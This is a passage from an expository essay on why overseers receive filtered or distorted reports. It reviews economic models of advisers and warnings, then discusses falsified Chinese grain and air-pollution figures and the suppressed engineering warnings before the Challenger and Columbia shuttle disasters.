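| Cancel if the chance is below 1/3 | £81,000 | £27,000 | £0 | £55,000 | £158,000 |
| Cancel if the chance is below 1/2 | £120,000 | £60,000 | £0 | £85,000 | £140,000 |

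Cancelling every losing project saves the director £45,000 on average but adds £45,000 to the bonuses, so she gains nothing by asking for warnings. She does better to cancel only the worst projects and continue some that she expects to lose money. Levitt and Snyder prove more generally that whenever the director wants hard work, she should continue some losing projects, and should pay a manager who warns her more than one who fails without warning but less than one who succeeds.

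The policy is hard to keep. Suppose she has promised to cancel only if the chance of success is below one third, and he reports a 40% chance. Continuing would lose her £108,000 on average, so she is tempted to cancel anyway. If he expects her to cancel, he tells her all is well, because admitting the problem would earn him £27,000, while hiding it gives him a 40% chance of £81,000, worth £32,400 on average. Unless she can bind herself, he will believe only a policy of cancelling every project that is expected to lose money. With some other numbers, that policy leaves her worse off than if she had never sought a warning, and in Levitt and Snyder's model she then stops seeking one.

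She could instead leave the decision to the manager and keep the same bonuses, and he would then cancel exactly the projects she had promised to cancel. Levitt and Snyder add that an overseer can commit herself by being too busy to interfere. The director's dozen other projects could therefore be useful, although they may also leave too little time to read the warning.

Levitt and Snyder value independent auditors for the same reason. Auditors didn't create the situation they are describing, so they have no reason to hide it. But Levitt and Snyder acknowledge that an auditor who has overlooked a fraud now has a mistake of his own to conceal, and that a manager may hire a consultant to support his position. Their real-world evidence is all anecdotal, because systematic data on early warnings did not exist.

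### Loyal and less able advisers

So far the director has had no choice of manager, but overseers often choose whom to listen to, and a ruler may have reasons to avoid the best candidate. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) summarises the argument that a competent adviser makes the regime more stable but may also be more likely to rebel, so rulers of fragile regimes tend to appoint loyal but less able people.

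Suppose there is a 10% chance of a plot each year, and any undetected plot succeeds. An able vizier detects nine plots in ten, and a mediocre one detects five. The mediocre vizier never rebels, but the able one has a 1% chance each year of overthrowing a secure ruler and a 6% chance of overthrowing a weak one. A secure ruler's yearly risk of losing power is then about 2% with the able vizier and 5% with the mediocre one, so he picks the able one. A weak ruler's risk is about 7% with the able vizier and 5% with the mediocre one, so he picks the mediocre one.

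The weak ruler will miss half the plots against him even though his vizier hides nothing. The vizier says all is well because he believes it, so this is honest error, not filtering. Rewarding candour wouldn't help, since he is already candid. A director who fears that a gifted deputy will take her job is in a milder version of the same position. How far the model applies to real regimes is a matter of judgement. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of its creators called it a "toy model" that illustrates events well but is often impractical for precise forecasts.

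### Rivals with evidence

An obvious remedy for a biased source is to ask another one. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that faith in competition between sources has motivated both free speech protections and the adversarial court system. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined when that faith is justified if the parties can withhold evidence but can't falsify it.

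If the overseer already knows what evidence should exist and what each party wants, she may not need competition between the parties, because she can draw the right conclusion from one party's silence. If she is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough to bring out all the information, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that, for every possible truth, somebody must want it known.

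The director who reads nothing into silence values every silent project at 0.5, so her manager hides all certificates below that. A second manager on the same project would hide them too. But if another department wants the billing system's budget and receives copies of the certificates, it will show her every result below 0.5. The manager will show her every result above it, so she learns everything without having to infer anything from silence. If the other department sees only half the certificates, half the bad results stay hidden, however much it wants the budget.

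Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) gives a reason to want partisans even when a neutral investigator is available. Suppose a director can cancel a project, expand it or carry on as before, and she pays an investigator a bonus if his evidence changes the plan. Once he finds a good reason to cancel, he stops looking, because an equally good reason to expand would leave the plan unchanged and lose him the bonus. If she pays him a flat fee instead, he may never start looking. With two advocates, one of whom gains if she cancels and the other if she expands, each has a reason to search. Each will also conceal whatever hurts his case, as Migrow and colleagues point out in describing the model, though neither can forge evidence. The concealment does less damage than with a single source because somebody else is looking for the same facts.

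### Which way the advisers lean

Rivalry works less well when advisers bring only opinions. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) model an overseer who consults two biased experts one after the other. Consulting both never helps her if they lean the same way, but always does if they lean in opposite directions. In the latter case, the whole truth may come out if the experts can answer each other in an extended debate.

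The billing example suggests why. If the manager exaggerates the project's prospects, a second adviser who also wants a higher estimate has no reason to contradict him, but one who wants a lower estimate does. The second adviser must still be moderate enough for the director to believe him. Krishna and Morgan's 1999 working paper adds that a group of extreme advisers has no value.

Other models qualify both parts of this advice. Shih En Lu (2017) studied several advisers and required that the results still hold if the advisers observe the truth with a little noise. In that setting, advisers with small and opposite biases are still the best choice, but the overseer never learns the whole truth. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* contradicts Krishna and Morgan more directly. In its model, which is based on delegating choices to experts, a second expert can help even if he is as biased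 as the first or more so, and the overseer prefers equal biases to opposite ones. Whether two like-minded advisers are better than one therefore depends on both what they want and how she uses their advice.

### Choosing someone who disagrees

An adviser can want exactly what the overseer wants and still disagree with her about the facts. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) studies advisers who all share the overseer's goals and can find evidence equally easily, but start with different expectations. The adviser decides how hard to look for evidence, and he can withhold what he finds but can't falsify it.

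Suppose the director expects the billing system to launch on time and an adviser expects it to be ten months late. Good evidence would count for 80% of anyone's revised estimate and prior opinion for 20%. The adviser expects the evidence to show a delay of about ten months, which would move the director's estimate from zero to eight months, so he has a strong reason to find it. An adviser who shares her opinion doesn't expect to change her mind, so he puts less effort into looking. The dissenter also has a motive to avoid coming back with nothing, because she would then suspect him of hiding evidence against his own view.

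Sometimes she will be right. If he finds that the project is ahead of schedule, he may say nothing, because the evidence would move her further from the decision he thinks best. Che and Kartik show that she should still choose someone who disagrees with her at least a little, because a small disagreement leads to appreciable extra effort and negligible withholding. The example also suggests that an overseer who mainly worries about missing bad news should choose a pessimist, since he searches for bad news and is tempted to hide good news.

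The benefit disappears if she lets the adviser make the decision, because he no longer has to persuade anyone. It also disappears if he agrees with her about the facts and only wants a different outcome, such as a longer schedule, because he then has no reason to expect the evidence to support it.

Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, question how far this holds. In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser chooses only how hard to look. Ilinov and colleagues suspect that if he could also choose what to look for, a dissenter would select evidence to persuade the overseer and wouldn't necessarily gather more of it. They recommend an adviser who leans the same way as the overseer but is less sure. In a simple version of their argument, the director is 80% confident in one of two suppliers, and the right choice is worth 1. An adviser who shares her confidence expects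 to gain only 0.2 from learning the truth, while an undecided one expects to gain 0.5. If an adviser needs an expected gain of more than 0.3 to justify the effort, only the undecided one investigates. The two papers differ on how much disagreement is healthy, but neither supports hiring an adviser who thinks exactly as she does.

### When a second adviser makes the first less honest

Migrow and colleagues show that adding an adviser may change how the others behave, which the discussion so far has assumed it does not. In their model, a leader has a little information of her own and can consult a loyal adviser, an expert who is better informed but more biased, or both. Each adviser has seen either a good sign or a bad one, and neither can prove which.

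If the leader consults only the expert, changing his report from bad to good raises her estimate by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. His bias is how far above the truth he wants her estimate to be. If it is below 0.125, half the jump, a lie would overshoot the estimate he wants by more than the truth would fall short of it, so he is honest. If she also consults the loyal adviser, and he misreads his sign one time in ten, she has more information, so the expert's report moves her estimate by only about 0.22. A lie then overshoots by less, and the limit for honesty under the paper's condition falls to 0.11.

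An expert with a bias of 0.12 is therefore honest if she consults him alone but useless if she also consults the loyal adviser. If the loyal adviser's own bias is small and advice costs little, she should consult both when the expert's bias is below 0.11, only the expert when it is between 0.11 and 0.125, and only the loyal adviser when it is higher still. The middle range is narrow here, but it means that as the expert grows more biased, the leader should, oddly, first drop the adviser who agrees with her.

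Migrow and colleagues use this to explain why new leaders replace inherited officials. If a new leader's views are far from her predecessor's, even highly competent officials may be too biased, from her point of view, to tell her the truth. The officials may also keep their politics private. If she comes to think they are more likely to share her views, she can sometimes bring the loyalists back alongside them.

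Advisers who compete for promotion can also become less useful. Cummins and Nyman (2013) modelled employees who gather information for investment decisions and are ranked against one another. The contest can turn them into yes-men whose decisions agree too closely with preconceived ideas. A director who makes two managers compete to get at the truth may therefore find that both repeat her own opinion. Paying each employee under a separate contract reduces the problem.

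### Two silent channels

The four-layer example shows how much a second source can be worth when none of these complications arise. With a single chain, in which each person passed on bad news with probability 0.8, silence left a 13% chance of trouble. Now give the director a second chain, also of four people, that starts from the same fact but shares no one with the first. The chance that both stay silent about a troubled project is 0.59 × 0.59 = 0.35. She hears about 13 of her 20 troubled projects instead of 8, and the probability of trouble when she has heard nothing is

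0.2 × 0.35 / (0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8) ≈ 0.08.

If the second chain only repeats the first, she is back at 13%, however many people she has spoken to. Most real cases lie in between. Two reports that reach her by different routes may both have come through the same team leader, and if he said nothing about a problem, neither report will mention it.

| Layers the two channels share | Troubled projects she hears about, out of 20 | Chance of trouble, given silence from both |
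|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 8% |
| 1 | 12 | 9% |
| 2 | 11 | 10% |
| 3 | 10 | 11% |
| 4 | 8 | 13% |

Adding more channels does not make up for a lack of independence. Suppose that half the time a shared cause, such as a company-wide instruction about what to report, either silences every channel or lets the news through all of them, and that otherwise the channels work independently. If ten such channels are all silent, the chance of trouble is still 7%, compared with 5% for three silent channels that are fully independent.

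The calculation also assumes that people go on passing bad news up at the same rate once they know about the second chain. They may pass on less if they each assume that someone in the other chain will report it. A drop from 0.8 to 0.7 at each step in both chains would wipe out the benefit of the second chain. The director would hear about roughly 8 of the 20 troubled projects, as she did with one chain, and the chance of trouble when she heard nothing would again be 13%.

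### What the models predict

These models make predictions about pay, career risk, and the number of sources versus their independence. They are useful here only if a set of reports could contradict those predictions.

If pay affects reporting, then changing who pays a source, or what for, should change its reports even when the people, their access and the facts stay the same. A source whose income depends on satisfying the party it judges should report more favourably than a back-check would justify, and the gap should shrink when somebody else pays a fixed fee. If the reports stayed equally flattering after that change, pay would be a poor explanation. In Prendergast's model, however, a source on a fixed fee may also stop looking very hard, so a fair test has to measure both the accuracy of the reports and the work that went into them.

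Career risk should matter most when the overseer's response to bad news harms the person who brought it. Levitt and Snyder's model predicts that people will stop giving warnings when admitting a problem is punished as heavily as failing, and that people with no responsibility for the project will speak more freely than those in charge of it. The kind of bad news that goes missing also gives evidence about the source. If he had verifiable evidence and could plausibly deny having it, the worst results should be missing. The worst news should still get through if he could offer only opinions and wanted a mildly flattering picture, but moderately bad news should be mistaken for good news.

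The more independent a second source is, the more it should help. Another inspector chosen and paid by the same company, or another rating agency paid by the same customers, should add little and may make the first source worse. An inspector who is paid by someone else and has his own access to the facts should change the reports even if he is the only inspector. To separate the effect of adding sources from the effect of changing who pays them, a researcher needs some cases in which only the number of sources rose and others in which only the payer changed.

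## Chinese local officials' reports on grain and on air pollution

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly while multiplying its harvests. The central government relied on provincial officials for figures on the country's grain harvest, and those officials knew that a low figure could end their careers. The famine that followed killed between 16 and 30 million people from 1959 to 1961, according to estimates cited in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016).

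Some fifty years later, city officials reported air pollution under a similar system, in which the central government set the targets and the officials who had to meet them supplied the figures. Researchers can check both sets of reports against more reliable data, because statisticians recalculated the harvests after the famine and the cities' pollution readings later came from automatic monitors.

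### A harvest that doubled on paper

In June 1958 officials of a commune (a large collective farm) in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare. Other places soon claimed more, and by September officials in Guangdong claimed about 450 tonnes of rice a hectare. The corrected figures for that year imply a national average of about 1.6 tonnes. People called these claimed records "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite, and the party newspaper celebrated them in hundreds of articles.

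Provincial totals were less exaggerated but still far too high. All 22 provinces that Fan and colleagues list overstated their 1958 output. Shandong reported four times its real harvest and Sichuan twice, while Jilin, which overstated its harvest least, reported 13% too much. Together the 22 provinces reported about 417 million tonnes when they had grown about 186 million.

The leaders in Beijing knew that the figures were inflated. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, sent Mao a national estimate of 425 million tonnes, which already allowed for local exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The later recalculation gave 200 million, so even the guaranteed minimum was 88% too high. In Crawford and Sobel's model the overseer knows the size of her adviser's bias and is right on average, but Tan knew only the direction of the bias. No single discount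 would have been right for both Shandong and Jilin. Fan and colleagues believe that wishful thinking also kept Mao from discounting enough.

The memoirs of Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, suggest that at least some of the offices reporting false totals knew they were false. His bureau had no local offices of its own and depended on provincial bureaus, which answered to provincial leaders. He advised the directors of the provincial bureaus to report whatever pleased those leaders but to keep the genuine figures in case the centre asked for them later.

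### How procurement followed the reports

The state was the only legal buyer of grain. From 1955 to 1957, it kept each area's sales quota fixed at a level based on past yields. In 1958 it began basing quotas on estimates of the coming harvest, so an optimistic report increased the amount of grain farmers had to sell.

Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes and the state takes 30%, roughly the usual share in the mid-1950s. The village keeps 70 tonnes. If its officials report 200 tonnes, the state takes 60 and the village keeps 40. At Shandong's rate of exaggeration, the state would claim 122 tonnes, more than the whole harvest.

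The real increase was smaller but still disastrous. Between 1957 and 1959 the amount of grain the state took rose by 40% while output fell by 13%, according to figures that He and Wu (2025) quote in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*. The state's share of the harvest therefore rose by about three fifths. Officials who had announced record yields could hardly admit that the grain did not exist, so they accused farmers of hiding it, searched their homes and withheld their rations.

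The false reports also affected decisions unrelated to quotas. Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with the reported surplus, and he proposed planting less grain to rest the soil. The area under grain fell by about 10% in 1959. Net grain exports reached 4.16 million tonnes that year, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s.

### What officials learned from Lushan

Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, challenged Mao at a party meeting at Lushan in 1959 with a long letter criticising the Leap's radicalism and the widespread false reporting of yields. The letter did not mention famine, but Mao still purged him. Local officials could see that someone of Peng's rank had lost his position for questioning the figures, and Fan and colleagues write that these officials kept reporting high output and covering up deaths.

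Mao had given similar signals before. In 1958 the leader of Henan lost his post for being cautious about Mao's policies, while Ke Qingshi, who supported them enthusiastically, joined the Politburo, the party's small ruling body. A few local officials did report shortages in 1959, but the central government told them to find their own solutions. Some months later they replied that they had the problem under control, although the famine had worsened. Officials who expected no grain in return for a warning had little reason to risk punishment by giving one.

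It is harder to show how much Lushan itself changed reporting. By the estimates in He and Wu, national output figures were 88% too high in 1958 and 59% too high in 1959, the year Peng fell. Fear may have kept the exaggeration from shrinking further, but national totals aren't enough to show that. A better test is to compare places where officials had more to fear with places where they had less.

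He and Wu make such a comparison using an earlier purge, the Anti-rightist Campaign that began in 1957, in which the party punished critics of its policies. They used local histories to find the number of victims in 1,389 counties. Officials in counties with more victims were later more likely to exaggerate output, and exaggerated it by more. They also took more grain from farmers. In a county with 226 victims, the chance that farmers kept less than a subsistence ration was 11 percentage points higher than in a county with 55, and the predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand rather than 26.

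Counties with a harsher purge might have differed in other ways, so He and Wu also compared counties that the Communists had captured slightly earlier or later in the civil war. Those captured later had more purge victims and more famine deaths. The study is still a draft, and many county histories give no victim numbers, but it supports the view that officials had learned to fear honest reporting before Lushan.

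### Ambition as a motive

Officials may also have exaggerated in the hope of promotion. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternates. Alternates had much to gain from promotion to full membership, while full members had little chance of reaching the Politburo. Kung and Chen reported that the excess procurement ratio was about 3% higher under alternates, with about 1.1 extra deaths per thousand people.

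These estimates are no longer safe to use. In 2023 the American Political Science Review, which published the article, issued an expression of concern. The editors warned that possible errors in the statistical models and in the calculation of some measures made the core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can rerun the analysis.

*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) narrows the comparison to leaders who ranked just above or just below the line between full and alternate membership. The gap in procurement between them was three times as large as the average gap between the two groups, which is what one would expect if promotion mattered most to those within reach of it. But Kung also co-wrote the disputed article, and a replication by someone else would be stronger evidence. Both studies also measure how much grain officials collected, which shows zeal and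 is only indirect evidence of false reports.

### Testing what the centre knew

Fan and colleagues asked whether local officials knew about the famine while the centre did not. Nobody recorded what either side believed, so they looked at what each side did with the grain it controlled. The centre decided how much grain to move out of each province. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the grain collected in their province to sell back to hungry peasants.

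The study covers 1954 to 1966 and measures the severity of the famine in four ways: lost output, death rates, the number of people born in each year who survived to a later census, and child deaths that women recalled in a 1988 survey. The table uses lost output and gives the estimated change in each flow for every 100 tonnes by which a province's harvest fell short of its 1955–57 average.

| Year | Grain moved out of the province (tonnes) | Grain sold back to peasants (tonnes) |
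|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1959 | +4 (not clearly different from zero) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (not clearly different from zero) | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

In 1954 and 1956, when floods ruined harvests, the central government took less grain from the provinces that had lost most. It did not do so in 1959 and 1960, although provincial officials were selling more grain back where harvests had failed. The other three measures suggest that in 1959 the centre took more from the provinces that were suffering most. Stocks in local granaries also fell where output had dropped. Li Xiannian, the vice-premier for the economy, later said that local officials commonly used stored grain without telling the centre.

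An official who quietly sends grain to starving villages knows that they are starving, whatever he writes to Beijing. The grain he sends is the same kind of evidence as the billing manager's decision to extend the old contract while reporting a June launch.

The evidence about the centre is weaker, because a government that knows of a famine may still choose not to act. Dikötter argues in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports from the countryside, knew of the horror and still pushed for more grain. Zhou (2016) draws on Chinese state archives in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* and likewise concludes that the Leap's failure was soon evident and that people "purposefully ignored" it.

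Fan and colleagues reply that mass death threatened Mao's power, and that he reversed course once he understood its scale. They say he learned on 24 October 1960 of the disaster in Xinyang, a prefecture where at least a million people had died. He then sent colleagues around the country and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province early in 1961. That year China imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain, and estimated deaths fell from about 10 million to 2 million.

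Leaders who expected hunger would have been unlikely to cut planting as they did, so false reports probably did mislead them in 1958 and early 1959. But the cut is weak evidence of what Mao knew by the spring of 1960. If Dikötter is right about that period, accurate reports would have saved fewer lives than Fan and colleagues suppose.

The test has another problem. The 1958 reform that gave provinces control over sell-back grain also set fixed net transfers for them, based on 1957 levels. Transfers may have failed to respond in 1959 partly because the centre had agreed not to change them.

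### Could the famine have happened without lies?

Meng, Qian and Yared explain China's Great Famine without assuming that anyone falsified harvest figures. The 2010 version of their paper, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, starts from two facts. Food production in 1959 was almost three times what the population needed to subsist. Regions that produced more food per person also had higher death rates, though one would normally expect the regions that grew least to be the hungriest.

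They attribute this to grain procurement that the government set in advance and couldn't easily adjust when the harvest fell. An invented example shows how this can leave the more productive region with less food. Suppose a person needs 200 kg of grain a year. A rich region normally grows 400 kg per person and the state takes 180, leaving 220. A poor region grows 250 and the state takes 40, leaving 210. Then output falls by 15% everywhere, but the state still takes the planned amounts. The rich region grows 340 kg per person and keeps 160, while the poor one grows 212 and keeps 172. Both regions are left with less than people need, and the shortfall is larger in the rich one.

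Fan and colleagues object that the system had been more flexible before. After the 1954 floods, the state cut grain procurement in Hubei from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent the province 0.45 million tonnes. They conclude that the system failed to adjust in 1959 because it lacked information. This comparison does not settle the question, because officials could report a flood without admitting fault, while reporting a collapse caused by the leader's own policy was much more dangerous.

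Inflexible procurement would explain why people died in the productive provinces even if every report had been honest. Inflated reports explain two things that it doesn't, why the state planted less grain in 1959 and why it took more grain than before. The two accounts also overlap, because the government in Meng, Qian and Yared's model can't easily collect new information, and false reports may have been one reason for that.

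### Too many blue skies

The lies in the pollution reports were much smaller. According to VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020), the central government set targets for cutting pollution and rewarded local governments that met them, but those governments reported their own results. Cities also counted "blue sky" days, when an air pollution index was 100 or below. For PM10, particles small enough to inhale, that meant a daily average of no more than 150 micrograms per cubic metre.

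A threshold like this makes some cheating visible. The weather doesn't depend on the threshold, so a city should have about as many days just above 100 as just below. In *'Effortless Perfection'* (2014), Ghanem and Zhang examined the daily figures that Chinese cities reported from 2001 to 2010. About half the cities had a suspicious break at the threshold, with too many days just below it. Dubious readings were more likely on days when false reporting was harder to detect.

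Their test detects a city that reports a 103 as a 99. It would miss a city that lowers every reading by a quarter, because the distribution would stay smooth. Detecting that kind of under-reporting requires a measurement the city doesn't control.

### When machines took over the readings

China automated its air pollution monitoring on different dates in different cities. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can technology solve the principal-agent problem?*, used those dates to make 654 separate comparisons of readings just before and just after the switch. Reported PM10 immediately rose 35% and stayed higher.

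The cities changed their systems on different dates, so a real rise in pollution could explain the jump only if pollution surged in city after city on the day each one switched. That is much less likely than a single dust storm coinciding with a switch made everywhere on the same morning. Greenstone and colleagues also checked satellite measurements of haze, which showed no matching jump in actual pollution.

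A rise of 35% means the old figures left out about a quarter of the pollution the new system recorded. A day with 200 micrograms would have appeared as 148, just low enough to count as blue.

Older equipment that read too low could explain some of the gap. In the 2020 working paper, Greenstone and colleagues reported that under-reporting was greater in cities with worse true pollution, whose officials had more to hide, and in poorer cities. Officials in poorer cities may have been under more pressure to put growth first, or they may have had worse instruments. The 35% is the whole difference between the old system and the new one, and deliberate falsification accounts for an unknown part of it.

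Residents had relied on the old figures too. After automation, online searches for face masks and air filters increased, and such searches predict purchases well. People had apparently been buying too little protection because official readings understated the pollution.

### Cotton in the air intake

Officials still have a career incentive to falsify pollution data when automatic monitors collect it. In 2016 environmental officials in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into a monitoring station's air intake, so the instrument, though working correctly, measured filtered air. The environment ministry had by then hired an outside company to run the station, but a local official had kept a key. Reviewers at the national monitoring centre noticed that the readings were implausibly low, and a court convicted the officials the following year. In 2018 another court convicted 16 people, including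 a former head of Linfen's environment bureau, for repeatedly interfering with monitors in that city.

The central government had already begun taking control of the national stations from the cities and paying contractors to run them, but this did not stop the tampering in Xi'an. From 2017 China's highest court and prosecutors also treated tampering with monitoring data as a crime. The convictions show that officials kept trying to tamper and that the central government caught some of them, but not how many it missed.

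The monitors still made cheating harder. Under the old system, an official could alter a figure at his desk. In Xi'an, someone had to enter the station repeatedly, and the tampering left physical traces and a reading that did not match those of other stations. A city can also improve its figures legally by spraying water or restricting traffic near the monitors. The readings are then accurate for the station but misleading about the air elsewhere.

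### The five questions

| | Grain, 1958–60 | Air, before automation | Air, after automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the source? | The party appointed officials, who reported on their own work | City governments reported on their own work | The centre chose the monitoring system and later the contractors |
| Who pays it? | The state, which promoted enthusiasts and punished doubters | City governments, which the centre rewarded for meeting targets | The centre, for the national stations |
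| What may it see? | The real harvest | The real readings | Only the air that reaches the intake |
| Who controls what it publishes? | Local leaders, and a press under central control | City governments | The centre |
| Does anyone check it? | Hardly anyone until late 1960 | Outsiders, with statistical tests | Data reviewers, and researchers with satellite data |

In both episodes local officials could see the true conditions, so better access would not have improved their reports. Automated pollution monitoring took the figures away from city officials, gave the central government control over publication and made comparison easier. These changes happened at the same time, so it is unclear from the jump in reported pollution which mattered most. But the central government kept its targets, and the tampering suggests that officials' motives had not changed much.

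Beijing could have checked the grain reports without new technology, by sending inspectors to weigh the crop from a few hundred fields chosen at random. Leaders did tour the countryside, but local officials staged what they saw. After Lushan, even an inspector who weighed the grain honestly might not have reported the result.

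## Engineers' warnings at NASA before the Challenger and Columbia losses

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. All seven people aboard each shuttle died. In both cases, engineers had raised concerns about the part that failed, but the people in charge either never heard those concerns or heard that they had been resolved. This did not require anyone at NASA to invent figures, as the Chinese officials had done.

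### The night before Challenger's launch

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and more hot gas had leaked past them than on any other flight. Rubber stiffens in the cold, so the engineers feared the rings would seal the joints too slowly.

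The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes a teleconference at 8:45 that evening between Thiokol's engineers and managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching unless the rings were at 53°F or warmer. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, disputed the engineers' reading of the data.

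Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private but took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior manager, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

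Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening he tried to prove that they weren't, and he couldn't. Because the data were inconclusive, the decision depended on which side had the burden of proof. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer, although Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. If the Commission is right, the managers behaved much like Prendergast's yes-men, since the customer had made clear what it wanted to hear.

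The objection got no further than Marshall. Shortly after the teleconference, Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. They discussed ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but not the O-rings. Mulloy thought the O-ring issue was resolved and was for his own level to handle. That afternoon, Reinartz's deputy had suggested warning Aldrich, but Reinartz had decided against it. At 5 a.m. the director of Marshall, William Lucas, heard that Thiokol had raised a concern and then withdrawn it, and he didn't pass that on either.

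After the accident, the Commission asked Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, the launch director and the director of the launch site whether they had known of Thiokol's objections, and all four said no. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. People tend to say such things after a disaster, so their testimony is weaker evidence than it sounds. But even Hardy, who was appalled by the engineers' recommendation, wouldn't have overruled it.

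### The flights missing from the discussion

During the teleconference someone pointed out that hot gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the leak at 53°F had been much worse, but when the others asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't. According to the Rogers Commission, the managers compared temperatures only for the seven flights with O-ring damage, four at 63°F or below and three at 66°F or above. Among those seven, temperature seems to make little difference, but including the undamaged flights shows a strong link between cold and damage.

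| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results. However, air temperature shows a similar contrast. According to an extract from the report in the Los Angeles Times (1986), damage occurred on 4 of 21 launches at 61°F or above and on every colder launch.

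The omitted data were all good news. Nobody had a reason to mention intact O-rings when discussing damage, so people left out the 17 uneventful flights and, with them, the evidence that cold was dangerous. The director could make the same mistake if the billing manager listed only the days on which refunds had failed. She might notice that half the failures fell on Mondays, but she would also need the days on which refunds worked to see that they failed every Monday and hardly ever on other days.

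Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, later blamed Thiokol's engineers for presenting their evidence badly. *Representation and Misrepresentation*, which Boisjoly co-wrote, objects that Tufte condemned the engineers without being sure of his facts. The engineers had little time and wrote some of their charts by hand that evening. But Thiokol and NASA had had a year since the 53°F flight to compare all the flights, and neither had done so.

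### Requests for pictures of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts found the impact on film the next day and e-mailed a report and video clips to people across NASA and its contractors. The films didn't show how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so engineers wanted the military to photograph Columbia in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which the news site Spaceflight Now reproduced, lists three separate requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

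Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, said she never learned of the requests. The New York Times (2003) reported that she had heard somebody wanted images and spent much of 22 January trying to find out who. One place she asked was the room where middle managers dealt with engineering problems during flights. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who had asked for images the day before, worked there.

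Another manager had already approached the Defense Department, and NASA withdrew the enquiry that day. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible, but didn't send it because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads. He and his colleagues were in much the same position as Lund, because they had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the images they needed as evidence.

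Hal Gehman, who chaired the Board, told Congress that bureaucracy had kept NASA from accepting a government mapping agency's offer of images. Furniss reported for Flightglobal that nobody knew whether the images would have changed the outcome. The Board also found, in a passage on Spaceflight Now, that the information available during the mission was adequate to determine what the foam had done to the wing. So NASA also had a problem with how it analysed that information and passed the analysis on.

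### What the slides left out

Engineers at Boeing, a shuttle contractor, estimated the damage with a model based on tests in which small pieces of debris hit the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. In the title of one slide, they wrote that the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the model tended to overestimate damage. They mentioned only at the bottom of the slide that Columbia's case was well outside the tests. They listed the foam's estimated volume as 1,920 cubic inches and the test pieces' volume as 3, but didn't state that the foam was 640 times as large.

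The Board reproduced the slide and said a senior manager could easily read it without realising that lives were at risk. It also criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers. Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board: The Boeing PowerPoint Slide*, called the Board's criticism astonishing and concluded that its members were frustrated with PowerPoint. Ham's team received even less information than the slide contained. On 24 January a manager gave the team a spoken summary of the engineers' work. He mentioned uncertainty about the foam's size and where it had hit, but also passed on the conclusion that it wouldn't cause a burn-through, and the team decided that the flight was safe.

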